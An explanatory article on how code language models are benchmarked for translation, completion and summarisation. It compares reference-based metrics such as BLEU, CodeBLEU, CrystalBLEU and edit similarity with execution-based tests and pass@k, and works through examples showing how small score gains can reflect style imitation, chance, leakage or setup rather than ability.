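# Evaluating code language models on translation, completion and summarisation: how the choice of benchmark shapes claims of improvement

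## The three tasks and what a claim of improvement compares

A code language model is a neural network that has learned to predict source code by training on large amounts of it. Programmers use these models to write, convert and explain software. To find out whether a change in training has improved a model, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test examples with a rule for scoring the output. Three tasks are common in this research: translating code from one programming language to another, completing unfinished code, and summarising code in words. A higher score on any of them may mean that the model does the task better, or only that its output looks more like the answers stored with the test.

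### The tasks

One small Python function is enough to show all three.

```
def area(w, h):
    return w * h
```

Code translation means rewriting a program in another language without changing what it does. A Java version of this function is `static int area(int w, int h) { return w * h; }`. Java requires a type for each number and the Python code gives none, so the model has to choose one. `double`, which allows fractions, would be as reasonable as `int`.

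Code completion has several variants. In next-token completion, the model predicts one token, the unit in which it reads and writes text (often a word, a symbol or part of a name). For example, after `return w *` it should produce `h`. In next-line completion, it predicts a whole line, such as `return w * h` after `def area(w, h):`. In a third variant, the model fills a gap given the code on both sides, as a programmer does when working in the middle of a file. If the line before the gap is `def area(w, h):` and the line after it is `return result`, a good filling is `result = w * h`.

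Code summarisation produces a short description in ordinary language. Here, the description might be "Compute the area of a rectangle" or "Multiply width by height". "Multiply two numbers" would also be true, but nearly useless.

All three tasks can have more than one good answer, but many benchmarks store only one. This stored answer, called the reference, usually comes from code or comments that a developer wrote.

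### Training changes, fine-tuning and prompting

A training change is any alteration to how a model is made, such as new data, a new learning objective or an added stage of training. Most of the training happens in pre-training, which *A Survey on Pretrained Language Models for Neural Code Intelligence* (Xu and Zhu, 2022) describes as learning general patterns from a massive body of unannotated code. The objective can be as simple as predicting the next token. It can also be guessing hidden tokens, or restoring a passage after researchers have deleted and shuffled parts of it. Some objectives are specific to code, such as recovering the names of functions and variables that researchers have replaced with placeholders.

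Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) distinguishes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from pairs of inputs and desired outputs, from reinforcement learning, where the model produces outputs and is trained to favour those that receive higher rewards. In benchmark research, the fine-tuning pairs usually come with the benchmark and have the same source as the test examples, so the model learns that collection's conventions, such as comment length and naming style, along with the task.

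The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put the task into a prompt, with no worked examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot). In *XCODEEVAL*, a benchmark built from programming-contest problems, Khan, Bari and colleagues (2023) only prompted OpenAI's models, but tested openly available models with and without fine-tuning.

The same score means different things after fine-tuning and after prompting. A fine-tuned model's score reflects how well it can learn the task from a given training set, while a prompted model's score reflects what it can already do and how well the prompt conveyed the expected form of answer. A prompted model that has never seen a benchmark's comments may lose points for writing two careful sentences where the reference has five words.

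### CodeXGLUE

The three tasks met on one leaderboard in 2021, when Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*, assembled 14 datasets covering ten tasks, eight of the datasets being older work by others. They wanted for code what shared test suites had already done for image recognition and language understanding. They supplied baseline models and invited other groups to send in results. The parts that matter here are these:

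| Task | Dataset | Training material | Test material | Headline metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Java to C# and back | CodeTrans | 10,300 function pairs | 1,000 function pairs | CodeBLEU |
| Completion, Python | PY150 | 100,000 files | 50,000 files for next-token tests; 10,000 lines | Mean of next-token accuracy and edit similarity on lines |
| Completion, Java | GitHub Java Corpus | 12,934 files | 8,268 files for next-token tests; 3,000 lines | As for Python |
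| Summarisation, six languages | CodeSearchNet, filtered | About 908,000 commented functions | About 53,000 commented functions | BLEU, smoothed for short texts |

BLEU measures how many of the output's short token sequences also occur in the reference. CodeBLEU adds matches in code structure, and edit similarity falls with the number of character changes needed to turn the output into the reference. All the headline metrics compare the output with what a developer wrote, without running any code.

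The headline scores are also averages, which can obscure individual results. For completion, Lu and colleagues average next-token accuracy with edit similarity for each language and then average the two languages. Their best model, CodeGPT-adapted, scored 75.11 and 69.84 on Python and 77.13 and 63.03 on Java, which gives 71.28 overall. A four-point gain in one of those four scores, with the others unchanged, would raise the overall score by one point. The overall score does not include the share of Python lines that the model reproduced exactly, which was 39.65%.

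CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code and its comments, had the highest overall score in translation, with 82.26 against 81.63 for a version of the language model RoBERTa adapted to code. Its lead came entirely from translating Java to C#. From C# to Java, it had the lower CodeBLEU score, 79.41 against 80.18.

A shared leaderboard did not produce a complete comparison either, because research groups chose only some of its tasks. In *Comparing the Pretrained Models of Source Code by Re-pretraining*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that nobody had evaluated any pre-trained code model on all of the CodeXGLUE datasets.

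### How developers test models now

Researchers still use scores of this kind for summarisation. *PassSum* (2026), which proposes using the structure of code to summarise it, reports BLEU and two related metrics, METEOR and ROUGE-L. The companies that build the strongest general models now mostly test them as agents instead. The model receives a job and a set of tools, often inside an existing code base, and works through many steps on its own.

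The coding results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* are typical. They cover command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0), software engineering (DeepSWE and FrontierCode), a set of internal database migrations and a composite index, but include no separate tests of translation, completion or summarisation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses several of the same benchmarks, as well as others such as SWE-bench Pro and ProgramBench. Tests on single functions are now used mainly for base models, which have been pre-trained but have not yet learned to follow instructions. *APTBench* (2025) uses two such tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, for the base versions of models and agent benchmarks for the instruction-following versions. General scores for the base versions poorly predicted how well the agents did.

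The older tasks still arise in practice. Moving a system to a new language or platform can involve a lot of translation. As evidence of what the models can do, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

The newer tests are no easier to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 1.4 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on DeepSWE (74.1% against 72.7%) and 20.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9% against 37.3%). A reader who saw only the DeepSWE result would think much less progress had been made than one who saw only the Terminal-Bench result. When the software company Cognition replaced its own benchmark with a harder one, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon grew from 7 points to 19, with Claude Opus 5.5 ahead on the new version.

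Outsiders also have difficulty tracing such a gain to a cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers' technical reports often omit the data recipe and the architecture for commercial reasons. Without these details, nobody outside the company can tell which training change produced the improvement, or whether any single change did. Causes are easier to isolate in the smaller models used in academic research, because a research group can train the same model twice and change only one thing.

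### A score that rises by one point

Suppose model A scores 60 on a benchmark. Its developers retrain it with a new pre-training objective, and it scores 61 on the same benchmark. They conclude that the new objective makes a better model.

Published claims of improvement are often about this size. In the CodeXGLUE summarisation test, Lu and colleagues compared two systems that differed only in the initial model for the encoder, the part that reads the code. The system that started from RoBERTa, which was trained only on natural language, scored 16.57 BLEU, and the one that started from CodeBERT scored 17.83. The gain of 1.26 is an average that weights six languages equally, although Ruby has 1,261 test functions and Python has 14,918. The gain was 3.00 points for JavaScript and 0.35 for Go, and without JavaScript the average gain drops to 0.92. The differences between later models are similarly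 small. In the published results that Niu and colleagues collected, CodeT5 scores 19.77, and four other models score between it and CodeBERT, two of them 0.01 points apart.

At least five explanations could account for model A's extra point.

- **Better ability.** The model now translates functions that it used to get wrong, or its summaries describe the code more accurately. This is what the makers want to claim.

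- **Closer imitation of the reference's style.** The content of the output is no better, but its wording has moved towards the stored answers. If the developers behind a dataset tend to write "Computes the area" and the model switches from "Compute" to "Computes", a similarity metric can rise. The CodeBERT result is open to this reading. CodeBERT's pre-training data consisted of functions and comments from CodeSearchNet, the same collection that supplied the summarisation test, so it had more practice than RoBERTa with the way those developers write. Both systems then received the same fine-tuning, which should narrow that advantage but may not remove it.

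- **A change of setup.** Something other than the training change differed between the two measurements. Published code models vary a great deal here: Niu and colleagues note that PLBART learned from 230 million functions in two languages and CodeT5 from 8.35 million in eight. The conditions of the test matter as well. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored about 81 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in one run and 83 in another, although both used the same harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). And OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message on FrontierCode which told it, among other things, to aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI adds that it did not optimise the message for the test.

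- **Chance.** Training involves random choices, and so does the selection of test examples. One point of exact match, the percentage of outputs identical to the reference, amounts to ten functions in a CodeTrans test of 1,000. Agent benchmarks are much smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* includes a version of Terminal-Bench with 66 tasks, where a single task is worth a point and a half. Artificial Analysis averages three attempts at each task, which steadies the score without adding any tasks.

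- **Leakage.** Test examples, or near copies of them, have found their way into the training data. A training change that brings in new data can bring in the answers too. Khan and colleagues tried to prevent this by setting aside 1,354 of their 7,514 problems before they made any training set. That protects against leakage from their own training data, but it cannot show what a company's model had already read elsewhere.

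Several of these can contribute to the same point of improvement. For example, model A's developers may have found a useful objective and also been lucky with the run they chose to report.

Even when luck, leakage and differences of setup have been ruled out, researchers disagree about what the score should measure. Some think it should measure similarity to a reference, since the reference records what a competent developer wrote. Others think code should be judged by its behaviour, which means running it on test inputs and checking the results. A third group would judge the output by its value to the people who read and use it, as rated by those people or by an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's output. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) take this third view, treating correctness as a minimum and grading code by whether a project's maintainers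 would accept it. Suppose a model completes the `area` function with `return h * w`. The completion scores 0 for exact match and 0.83 for edit similarity, and it passes any test that uses ordinary numbers. One would have to ask a programmer whether the reversed order matters to them.

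## The case for comparing output with a reference answer

The oldest way to score a model's code is by its similarity to the reference. The argument for it is that similarity can mislead on any single example, but over a thousand examples it should track quality well enough to tell two models apart.

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 for evaluating translations between human languages. It compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. For each n from one to four, it calculates the precision (p1 to p4), which is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

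Two rules prevent poor outputs from scoring well. Clipping gives an n-gram credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without it, an output consisting only of `i` repeated twenty times would have perfect single-token precision against any code containing an `i`. The brevity penalty (BP) lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference. Otherwise a model could score well by producing only the few tokens it predicted with high confidence.

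```
BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP = 1              if c > r
BP = e^(1 − r/c)    if c ≤ r
```

Here c is the length of the output in tokens and r is the length of the reference. The fourth root makes this a geometric mean, so the score is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Suppose `a` is a Java array of `n` integers, and the reference adds them up:

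```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
```

This line has 21 tokens, counting `++`, `+=` and each bracket as one. Two models produce these outputs:

```
for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) sum += a[i];
for (int x : a) sum += x;
```

The first loop runs one step too far. Java numbers the elements from 0 to n − 1, so the loop tries to read an element that does not exist and the program stops with an error. The second is correct and goes through the array without an index.

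| n-gram length | Matches, wrong loop | Matches, correct loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 21 | 8 of 11 |
| 2 | 18 of 20 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 16 of 19 | 2 of 9 |
| 4 | 14 of 18 | 0 of 8 |

In the wrong loop, the one changed token stops one token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four from matching the reference. The product of the four precisions is 0.561 and its fourth root is 0.866. The wrong loop and the reference both have 21 tokens, so there is no brevity penalty, and the BLEU score is 86.6. The correct loop shares no run of four tokens with the reference, so it scores 0. Even if it had shared one, the brevity penalty would have multiplied its score by 0.40.

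Smoothing, which CodeXGLUE applies to its summaries, raises such zeros. One common method adds one to both the matches and the totals for runs of two tokens or more. With this method, the correct loop scores 13.1 and the wrong one 87.2. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) reports that different smoothing methods can give the same summary different scores.

BLEU's original design had two protections against this kind of result. It pools the counts over a whole test set before computing the precisions, so a zero on one line does little harm. It also accepts several references for the same example, so the correct output would have scored 100 if the benchmark had also stored the loop without an index. According to *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022), research on code summarisation almost always uses a single reference, which removes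 the second protection, and many papers on code score each example separately, which removes the first.

### Exact match, edit similarity and identifier match

Neither loop is identical to the reference, so both get 0 for exact match.

Edit similarity counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, a number known as the Levenshtein distance:

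```
edit similarity = 1 − (character edits) / (length of the longer text)
```

The wrong loop has 41 characters and differs from the reference by one character, so it scores 1 − 1/41, or 97.6%. The correct loop needs 19 edits to match the 40-character reference, so it scores 52.5%.

Identifier match looks only at names, such as those of variables, functions and classes. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *In Line with Context*, collect the names in each text into a set and compute:

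```
precision = shared names / names in the output
recall    = shared names / names in the reference
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The reference and the wrong loop both use the names `i`, `n`, `sum` and `a`, so the wrong loop scores 100%. The correct loop uses `x`, `a` and `sum`. It shares only `a` and `sum` with the reference, which gives a precision of 2/3, a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 57.1%.

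| Metric | Wrong loop (`<=`) | Correct loop (no index) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU, no smoothing | 86.6 | 0 |
| BLEU, smoothed | 87.2 | 13.1 |
| Edit similarity | 97.6 | 52.5 |
| Identifier match (F1) | 100 | 57.1 |

The example is extreme, chosen to make resemblance and correctness differ as much as a single line allows. However, *Beyond BLEU* (2026) found that real translations with very high BLEU scores also frequently failed a check of their results.

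Identifier match is better than edit similarity at catching the mistakes its users care about. A model completing code inside a large project often has to call a function defined in another file, and it may call the wrong one. *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes `processData(product, quantity)` where the project needs `processPurchase(product, quantity)`. Edit similarity is 79% because most of the characters agree. Identifier match is 67%, and a stricter version that requires all the names to agree gives 0. *Better Call Grep* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of searching a project's files by keyword before completing code, reports both versions of identifier match.

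### CodeBLEU

All of these metrics treat code as text. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, argued that this throws away what makes code different from prose: it has a small stock of keywords, a strict tree structure and a definite meaning. Their metric adds three parts to BLEU, one for each:

```
CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted match + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match
```

The weighted match is a single-token precision in which keywords such as `for` and `int` count five times as much as other tokens, with the same brevity penalty. For the syntax match, a parser turns both programs into trees that show how expressions and statements nest. Ren and colleagues remove the leaves from the trees so that names do not affect the score, which is the share of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the output. The data-flow match links each variable to the source of its value,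 replaces the names with numbers, and takes the share of the reference's links that also occur in the output.

The basic version of CodeBLEU gives each of its four parts a weight of 0.25. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the output differs from the reference only in calling a local variable `c` instead of `d`, and it scores 75.71 on BLEU and 88.04 on CodeBLEU. The data-flow match is meant to detect outputs that look like the reference but compute something entirely different. In another example, the output returns `x` where the reference returns `y`. It scores 95.47 on BLEU and 100 on the syntax match, but its data-flow match is lower because the returned value comes from a different source.

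CodeBLEU does not help with the wrong loop. The comparison sign is a leaf of the syntax tree, so the trees are identical once their leaves are stripped, and changing the sign does not alter how values flow between variables. Both structural parts should therefore be 100. With a weighted match of 96.6, CodeBLEU comes to 95.8, nine points more than BLEU. The correct loop would score at most 58.5, even with full marks for structure, which it would not receive. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which put most of the score on structure and would raise the wrong loop to 98.3.

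### Why researchers still use a reference

Despite results like these, people still regularly use the metrics in 2026 and have reasons for choosing them.

Running code takes a lot of work when the code belongs to a large project. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, compared the accuracy and energy use of 25 openly available models. For part of the study they used RepoBench, where the model predicts the next line of a file and may need information from other files. Running the completions for their 2,100 problems would have meant resolving every project's dependencies and building it. They decided that this would severely limit the study's scale and reproducibility, so they used exact match and edit similarity instead. They did run the code for their other benchmark, McEval, whose 1,038 problems are small and self-contained and come with a container that has everything installed.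 Their choice of measure depended largely on how practical it was to run the code.

A similarity score requires only the two texts, neither of which has to be a complete program. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) tests completion on 999 statements from 93 Python projects, each cut at a random character because a programmer may ask for help in the middle of a word. Edit similarity can score the missing half of a variable name as easily as a whole line.

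Hu and colleagues avoided tests for a different reason. Their model had to write the bodies of functions inside existing projects, and when they ran the results, the scores varied considerably between runs. The same output could pass once and then fail because of a small problem in the environment, unrelated to the model. They concluded that such scores could mislead and reported four similarity metrics. This is a serious objection to badly controlled tests, because a difference of one or two points means nothing if the scores for the same outputs can vary by that much. It is a weaker objection to testing in general, since a fixed container like McEval's removes much of the variation. A stable metric can also still measure the wrong thing, as edit similarity would have done by giving the faulty loop 97.6% every time.

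Testing also requires somebody to write the problems and tests by hand for each new language or kind of task, as Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues (2022) note in *Out of the BLEU*, a study of metrics for generated code. BLEU and edit similarity can be used on any language immediately. CodeBLEU takes more setup because it needs a parser and a list of keywords for each language, but it doesn't need a compiler or a working program.

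They also worried that small models would pass too few tests to be ranked. Results from Alizadeh and colleagues partly support this. DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion parameters solved 3.79% of the Rust problems in McEval (13 of 343), so a comparison between two models at that level would depend on a handful of problems. But Gemma with about 2 billion parameters solved 20.12% of the Rust problems, so the worry now applies to the weakest models rather than to small ones in general.

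A more lasting argument is that failed outputs are not all equally bad. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the task of removing the empty (`None`) values from a Python dictionary. One answer loops over the entries and keeps those with a value, but has an extra bracket. Another just lists all the values. Neither passes a test, but a programmer could fix the first in a moment and would have to discard the second. Lu and colleagues defended edit similarity in CodeXGLUE on the same ground, as a measure of the effort a developer needs to correct a line. It does reflect how little typing the faulty loop needs, since one keystroke fixes it, but noticing that the loop needs fixing may take much longer.

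Partial credit matters most where exact matches are rare. Hu and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini surrounding code selected by six different methods for the 355 functions of RepoExec, a benchmark of Python functions taken from real projects. None of the methods led to a single exact match, but their edit similarity scores ranged from 24.47 to 49.27. The ranking of the methods still depended on the metric. GraphCoder came second of the six by edit similarity and last by identifier match.

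Averaging BLEU scores can also hide which model is more useful. Evtikhiev and colleagues imagine two models that both average 50. One scores 50 on every example, and all its outputs are nearly useless. The other scores 100 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, so half of its code is perfect, and a user would prefer it. To show that code scoring near 50 can be useless, they cite a real output for the task of joining a list of strings. It scores 48.09, but it builds a set from the wrong strings and joins nothing.

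Continuity with earlier work is another common reason. Alizadeh and colleagues used the metrics of the original RepoBench paper so that readers could compare the results, Wang and colleagues did the same with the metrics of the CrossCodeEval benchmark, and *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* cites consistency with prior studies. Reusing metrics is sensible for finding out whether a new method beats an old one, but a metric can then remain standard long after the reasons for choosing it have weakened, because each new paper has to match the last.

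The strongest argument for comparing output with a reference answer is that it can check whether code follows a project's conventions. This is the only argument that would still hold if running code were effortless. Alizadeh and colleagues concede that exact match and edit similarity look too strict, since correct code can use different names from the reference. But a model working inside a project has examples of that project's naming in its input, so they expect it to follow those conventions as well as produce working code. Tests cannot check this. If a code base uses `customer` everywhere, a function that calls a customer `c7` is a worse contribution even if it passes every test, and a similarity metric lowers its score.

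If a convention is visible in the files the model receives, following it is part of the job, and a training change that raises the score in this way has improved the model. But learning a convention that is only a habit of the people whose code went into the dataset does not help on anybody else's project. The score rises in both cases. It also rises when the output matches choices that follow no convention, such as whether to go through an array with an index.

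### The ratings behind CodeBLEU

Defenders of similarity metrics can argue that a few trick examples hardly matter if the scores agree with programmers' judgement of real outputs. Ren and colleagues tested this agreement for CodeBLEU on three tasks: writing Java from a description, translating Java to C#, and fixing bugs in Java functions (code refinement). They compared four systems on each of the first two tasks and three on the last, and computed the metrics on 500 test examples per task. Ten people who knew both languages then rated the systems' outputs for 50 examples on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

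The translations came from an older statistical method, a neural network without pre-training, the same kind of network starting from CodeBERT, and human experts.

| Translation, Java to C# | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical method | 44.53 | 13.2 | 45.71 | 3.25 |
| Neural network | 54.84 | 31.75 | 61.14 | 3.771 |
| Neural network with CodeBERT | 80.18 | 60.2 | 82.74 | 4.036 |
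| Human experts | 81.14 | 63.5 | 84.75 | 4.252 |

Ren and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric and the ratings. This correlation is 1 when the metric's scores, plotted against the ratings, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

| Correlation with ratings | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java from a description | 0.967 | 0.912 | 0.977 |
| Translation | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
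| Code refinement | 0.923 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

These high correlations support the first view, but each rests on only three or four points, because Ren and colleagues correlated the average scores of whole systems. All three metrics ranked the systems in the same order as the raters did on every task. The difference between a correlation of 0.940 and one of 0.970 therefore reflects only the spacing of the systems' scores, and with four systems a modest change in one average rating could reverse it. In translation, CodeBLEU's correlation was 0.002 higher than that of exact match, and its syntax match component alone reached 0.977, higher than the full metric.

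The human experts' translations were identical to the reference in 63.5% of cases and had a CodeBLEU score of 84.75, so a model with a CodeBLEU score in the mid-eighties on this test is already as close to the reference as skilled people are. Further gains would have to come largely from predicting which of several good versions the original developers had picked.

A given score doesn't mean the same thing on every task. The weakest system for code refinement had a BLEU score of 90.35 but an average rating of 1.378, close to "very bad". In translation, a BLEU score of 54.84 went with an average rating of 3.771. In code refinement, a buggy function and its repaired version are nearly the same text, so a system can leave the bug in and its output will still resemble the reference answer.

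The size of the gaps between systems matters for a claim of improvement. The neural network without pre-training scored 15 CodeBLEU points above the statistical method and more than 21 below the one with CodeBERT. Agreement between CodeBLEU and the raters over such large gaps is weak evidence that they would agree about a training change that adds one point. The refinement task is closer to that case, with gaps of 1.35 and 1.69 points, and the raters again preferred the system with the higher score. This is encouraging, but it is only two comparisons. Ren and colleagues also showed that the gaps were larger than chance differences between test examples would explain, so the differences in score are reliable, but they may not reflect differences in quality.

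### CrystalBLEU

Some of the faults of BLEU can be repaired without giving up the reference. One of them is that code is full of set phrases. Take a loop that has nothing to do with adding up an array and instead fills a different array with zeros:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) b[i] = 0;
```

Its BLEU score against the reference from the worked example is 72.0. Nearly all of that score comes from the loop header, which Java programmers write in the same form thousands of times.

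In *CrystalBLEU*, Eghbali and Pradel (2022) call such sequences trivially shared n-grams and leave them out. Their published code counts every n-gram of one to four tokens in a large collection of programs, takes the k most frequent, and ignores those when it calculates BLEU. The code excludes them from both the matches and the totals, so containing them neither raises nor lowers an output's score. The rest of the formula is unchanged and, like BLEU, the metric is fast, works for any language, and can score incomplete code.

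If the ignored list contains every n-gram in that loop header, the zero-filling loop has no matching four-token run left, and its score drops from 72.0 to 0.

Eghbali and Pradel tested CrystalBLEU on two existing datasets and on a new one of programs labelled as equivalent. They measured distinguishability, which *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of large and small models that uses CrystalBLEU, describes as the ratio between the scores of equivalent pairs of programs and the scores of different ones. CrystalBLEU separated similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as BLEU and an earlier variant of BLEU for code. A metric can improve this ratio just by giving unrelated programs lower scores, which is mostly what CrystalBLEU is designed to do. It suits the detection of copied code, a use that *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) examines, because the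 aim there is to measure resemblance itself.

CrystalBLEU requires choosing how many of the most frequent n-grams to ignore. *David vs. Goliath* ignores the top 500 and gives 100 to 1,000 as the best range for Java and C++. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) ignores only 50. Two CrystalBLEU scores are comparable only if they use the same number and the n-gram counts come from the same collection of programs.

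Models that already write plausible code rarely confuse adding up an array with clearing one. Their mistakes are more often like the wrong loop, which has one incorrect sign. CrystalBLEU changes the scores little in such cases. Even when it ignores the header's n-grams, the loop that crashes still scores 73.3, and the correct loop without an index still scores 0.

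## The case for running the code

People write programs to run them, so many researchers judge a model's code by what it does and ignore how it looks. In the earlier array-sum example, the loop without an index passes a single test run and the one with `<=` fails it, which reverses their ranking under BLEU, CodeBLEU and edit similarity.

### How an execution test works

A benchmark needs software that can take thousands of answers and decide, without human help, which ones work. Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTransBenchmark*, built such a system for translation. It follows the usual steps:

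1. The model receives the source program and generates a translation.
2. A script extracts the code from the answer and drops any explanation around it.
3. A compiler for the target language turns the code into an executable program. Python code skips this step.
4. The program runs on stored inputs, with a time limit.
5. The script compares the results with the expected ones.
6. The script assigns the translation to one of five classes.

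For a Java function that should add up an array, the classes could arise like this:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Compile error | The code adds to `sum` without declaring it |
| Runtime error | The loop reads past the end of the array and crashes |
| Wrong output | The loop starts at the second element |
| Timeout | The loop never increases `i`, so it never ends |
| Pass | The reference loop or the loop without an index |

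Running model-generated code carries some risk because nobody has checked it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran such code in a sandbox that isolated it from the host machine and the network.

The rule used to extract code from a model's answer can change which model scores higher. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied four extraction rules to the same answers from eight models. When they removed only the marks that set off a block of code, Codestral, a model trained for programming, passed on 23.68% of translations, slightly behind Dolphin-Mixtral with 24.43%. With a more tolerant rule, which classifies each line as code or prose, Codestral passed on 56.29% and Dolphin-Mixtral on 27.53%. Under the first rule, a training change that only taught Codestral to stop adding remarks could have more than doubled its score.

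### Computational accuracy

Computational accuracy is the percentage of translated functions that return the same results as the reference on the test inputs. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues introduced it in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020), along with TransCoder, a model that learned to translate between C++, Java and Python without paired examples. They found that BLEU scores did not closely track computational accuracy.

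The test functions come from GeeksforGeeks, a website that publishes solutions to the same programming problems in several languages. Each test script contains the reference function and a gap for the translated one, and runs both functions on ten random inputs. Whole numbers must match exactly, while fractional numbers may differ by a small relative amount. If a function changes its arguments and returns nothing, the script compares the changed arguments. A translation must match the reference on all ten inputs to pass.

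The test inputs must be chosen carefully. One of the functions checks whether a number, supplied as text, is divisible by 13. Given random letters, it would nearly always return "false", so a translation that always returned "false" would pass. Lachaux and colleagues therefore alternated between letters, digits, and strings of zeros and ones. They also manually inspected every script whose function gave the same output on all ten inputs.

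### pass@k

A model that samples its answers may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The metric pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled outputs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues, who credit the metric to Kulal and colleagues (2019), used it for HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and writes the rest.

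One could simply draw k outputs for each problem and see whether any of them passes, but the result would vary a lot from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead generated a larger number of outputs, n (200 in their tests), counted the c outputs that passed, and calculated:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs that all fail. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly chosen outputs all fail. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

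Suppose a model generates ten outputs for a problem and three of them pass:

```
pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10   = 0.30
pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92
```

Chen and colleagues show that estimating the chance that at least one of five samples passes directly from the pass rate gives a result that is too low on average. For a pass rate of 0.3, this estimate is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83.

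The choice of k affects which model looks better. If one model solves every problem with three of its ten outputs, and another solves 30% of the problems with every output and the rest with none, both have a pass@1 of 30%. At k = 5, the first scores about 92% and the second still scores 30%.

Comparing pass@k at two values of k can also show what kind of improvement a training change has made. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *CodeGeeX*, fine-tuned their model on translation examples and tested it on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval in five languages. For translation from C++ to Java, pass@1 rose from 22.56% to 71.68%, while pass@100 rose from 64.08% to 85.84%. The original model could therefore already produce a correct translation for many problems within a hundred attempts, and much of the gain came from producing one more reliably.

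Pass@1 and pass@k at larger k sometimes favour different methods. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares rewarding a model only when its code passes every test with rewarding it for the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, rewarding the share gave a slightly higher pass@1 but a lower pass@k at larger k, so reporting a single k would have hidden the trade-off.

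### One correct answer among ten

Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of a model whose best output is picked by "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". Most users have no such oracle. TransCoder's results for Java to Python show how much this matters:

| Translation that counts | Computational accuracy |
|---|---|
| The only one, built from the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) | 35.0% |
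| The most probable of ten candidates from beam search | 49.0% |
| Any of the same ten candidates | 64.4% |

Beam search keeps several promising partial translations instead of committing to one. The model produced a correct translation within ten candidates for 64.4% of the functions, but its top answer was correct for only 49.0%. For the other 15.4% of functions, the search found a correct translation but the model gave a higher probability to a wrong one.

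The number of candidate translations allowed per function can also change which training method scores higher. Lachaux and colleagues trained TransCoder with and without the comments in its training code. From Java to Python with greedy decoding, the version without comments scored 46.4% and the version with comments 35.0%. When one correct translation among ten candidates was enough, the version with comments led by 64.4% to 62.9%.

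Whether it is fair to report the higher figure depends on how people will use the model. Somebody translating an old program can run the original to produce tests, then use them to choose among ten candidates. A programmer using completion in an editor usually has no tests for the unwritten code and wants to see one suggestion. To choose one output without tests, Chen and colleagues picked the one to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. With 100 outputs per problem, their best model solved 44.5% of HumanEval problems this way, compared with 77.5% when any correct output counted.

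### What running the code can establish

Any correct version of a program can pass an execution test, and a near miss earns no credit. *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation* (Rozière, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a Java function that prints a number in binary by repeatedly halving it with `x /= 2`. TransCoder copied that line into Python unchanged, but the correct Python line is `x //= 2`, which differs by one character. The copied line drops the remainder in Java but keeps the fraction in Python, so for the number 5 the Java function prints 1, 0, 1 and the Python version starts with 1, 0.5.

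Running the code rules out one rival explanation for a higher score, because a model cannot raise its pass rate just by picking up the naming habits of the people who wrote the reference. Leakage is still possible because a memorised solution also passes, which is why Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand. Chance and differences in setup could also explain the gain, as the extraction rules show.

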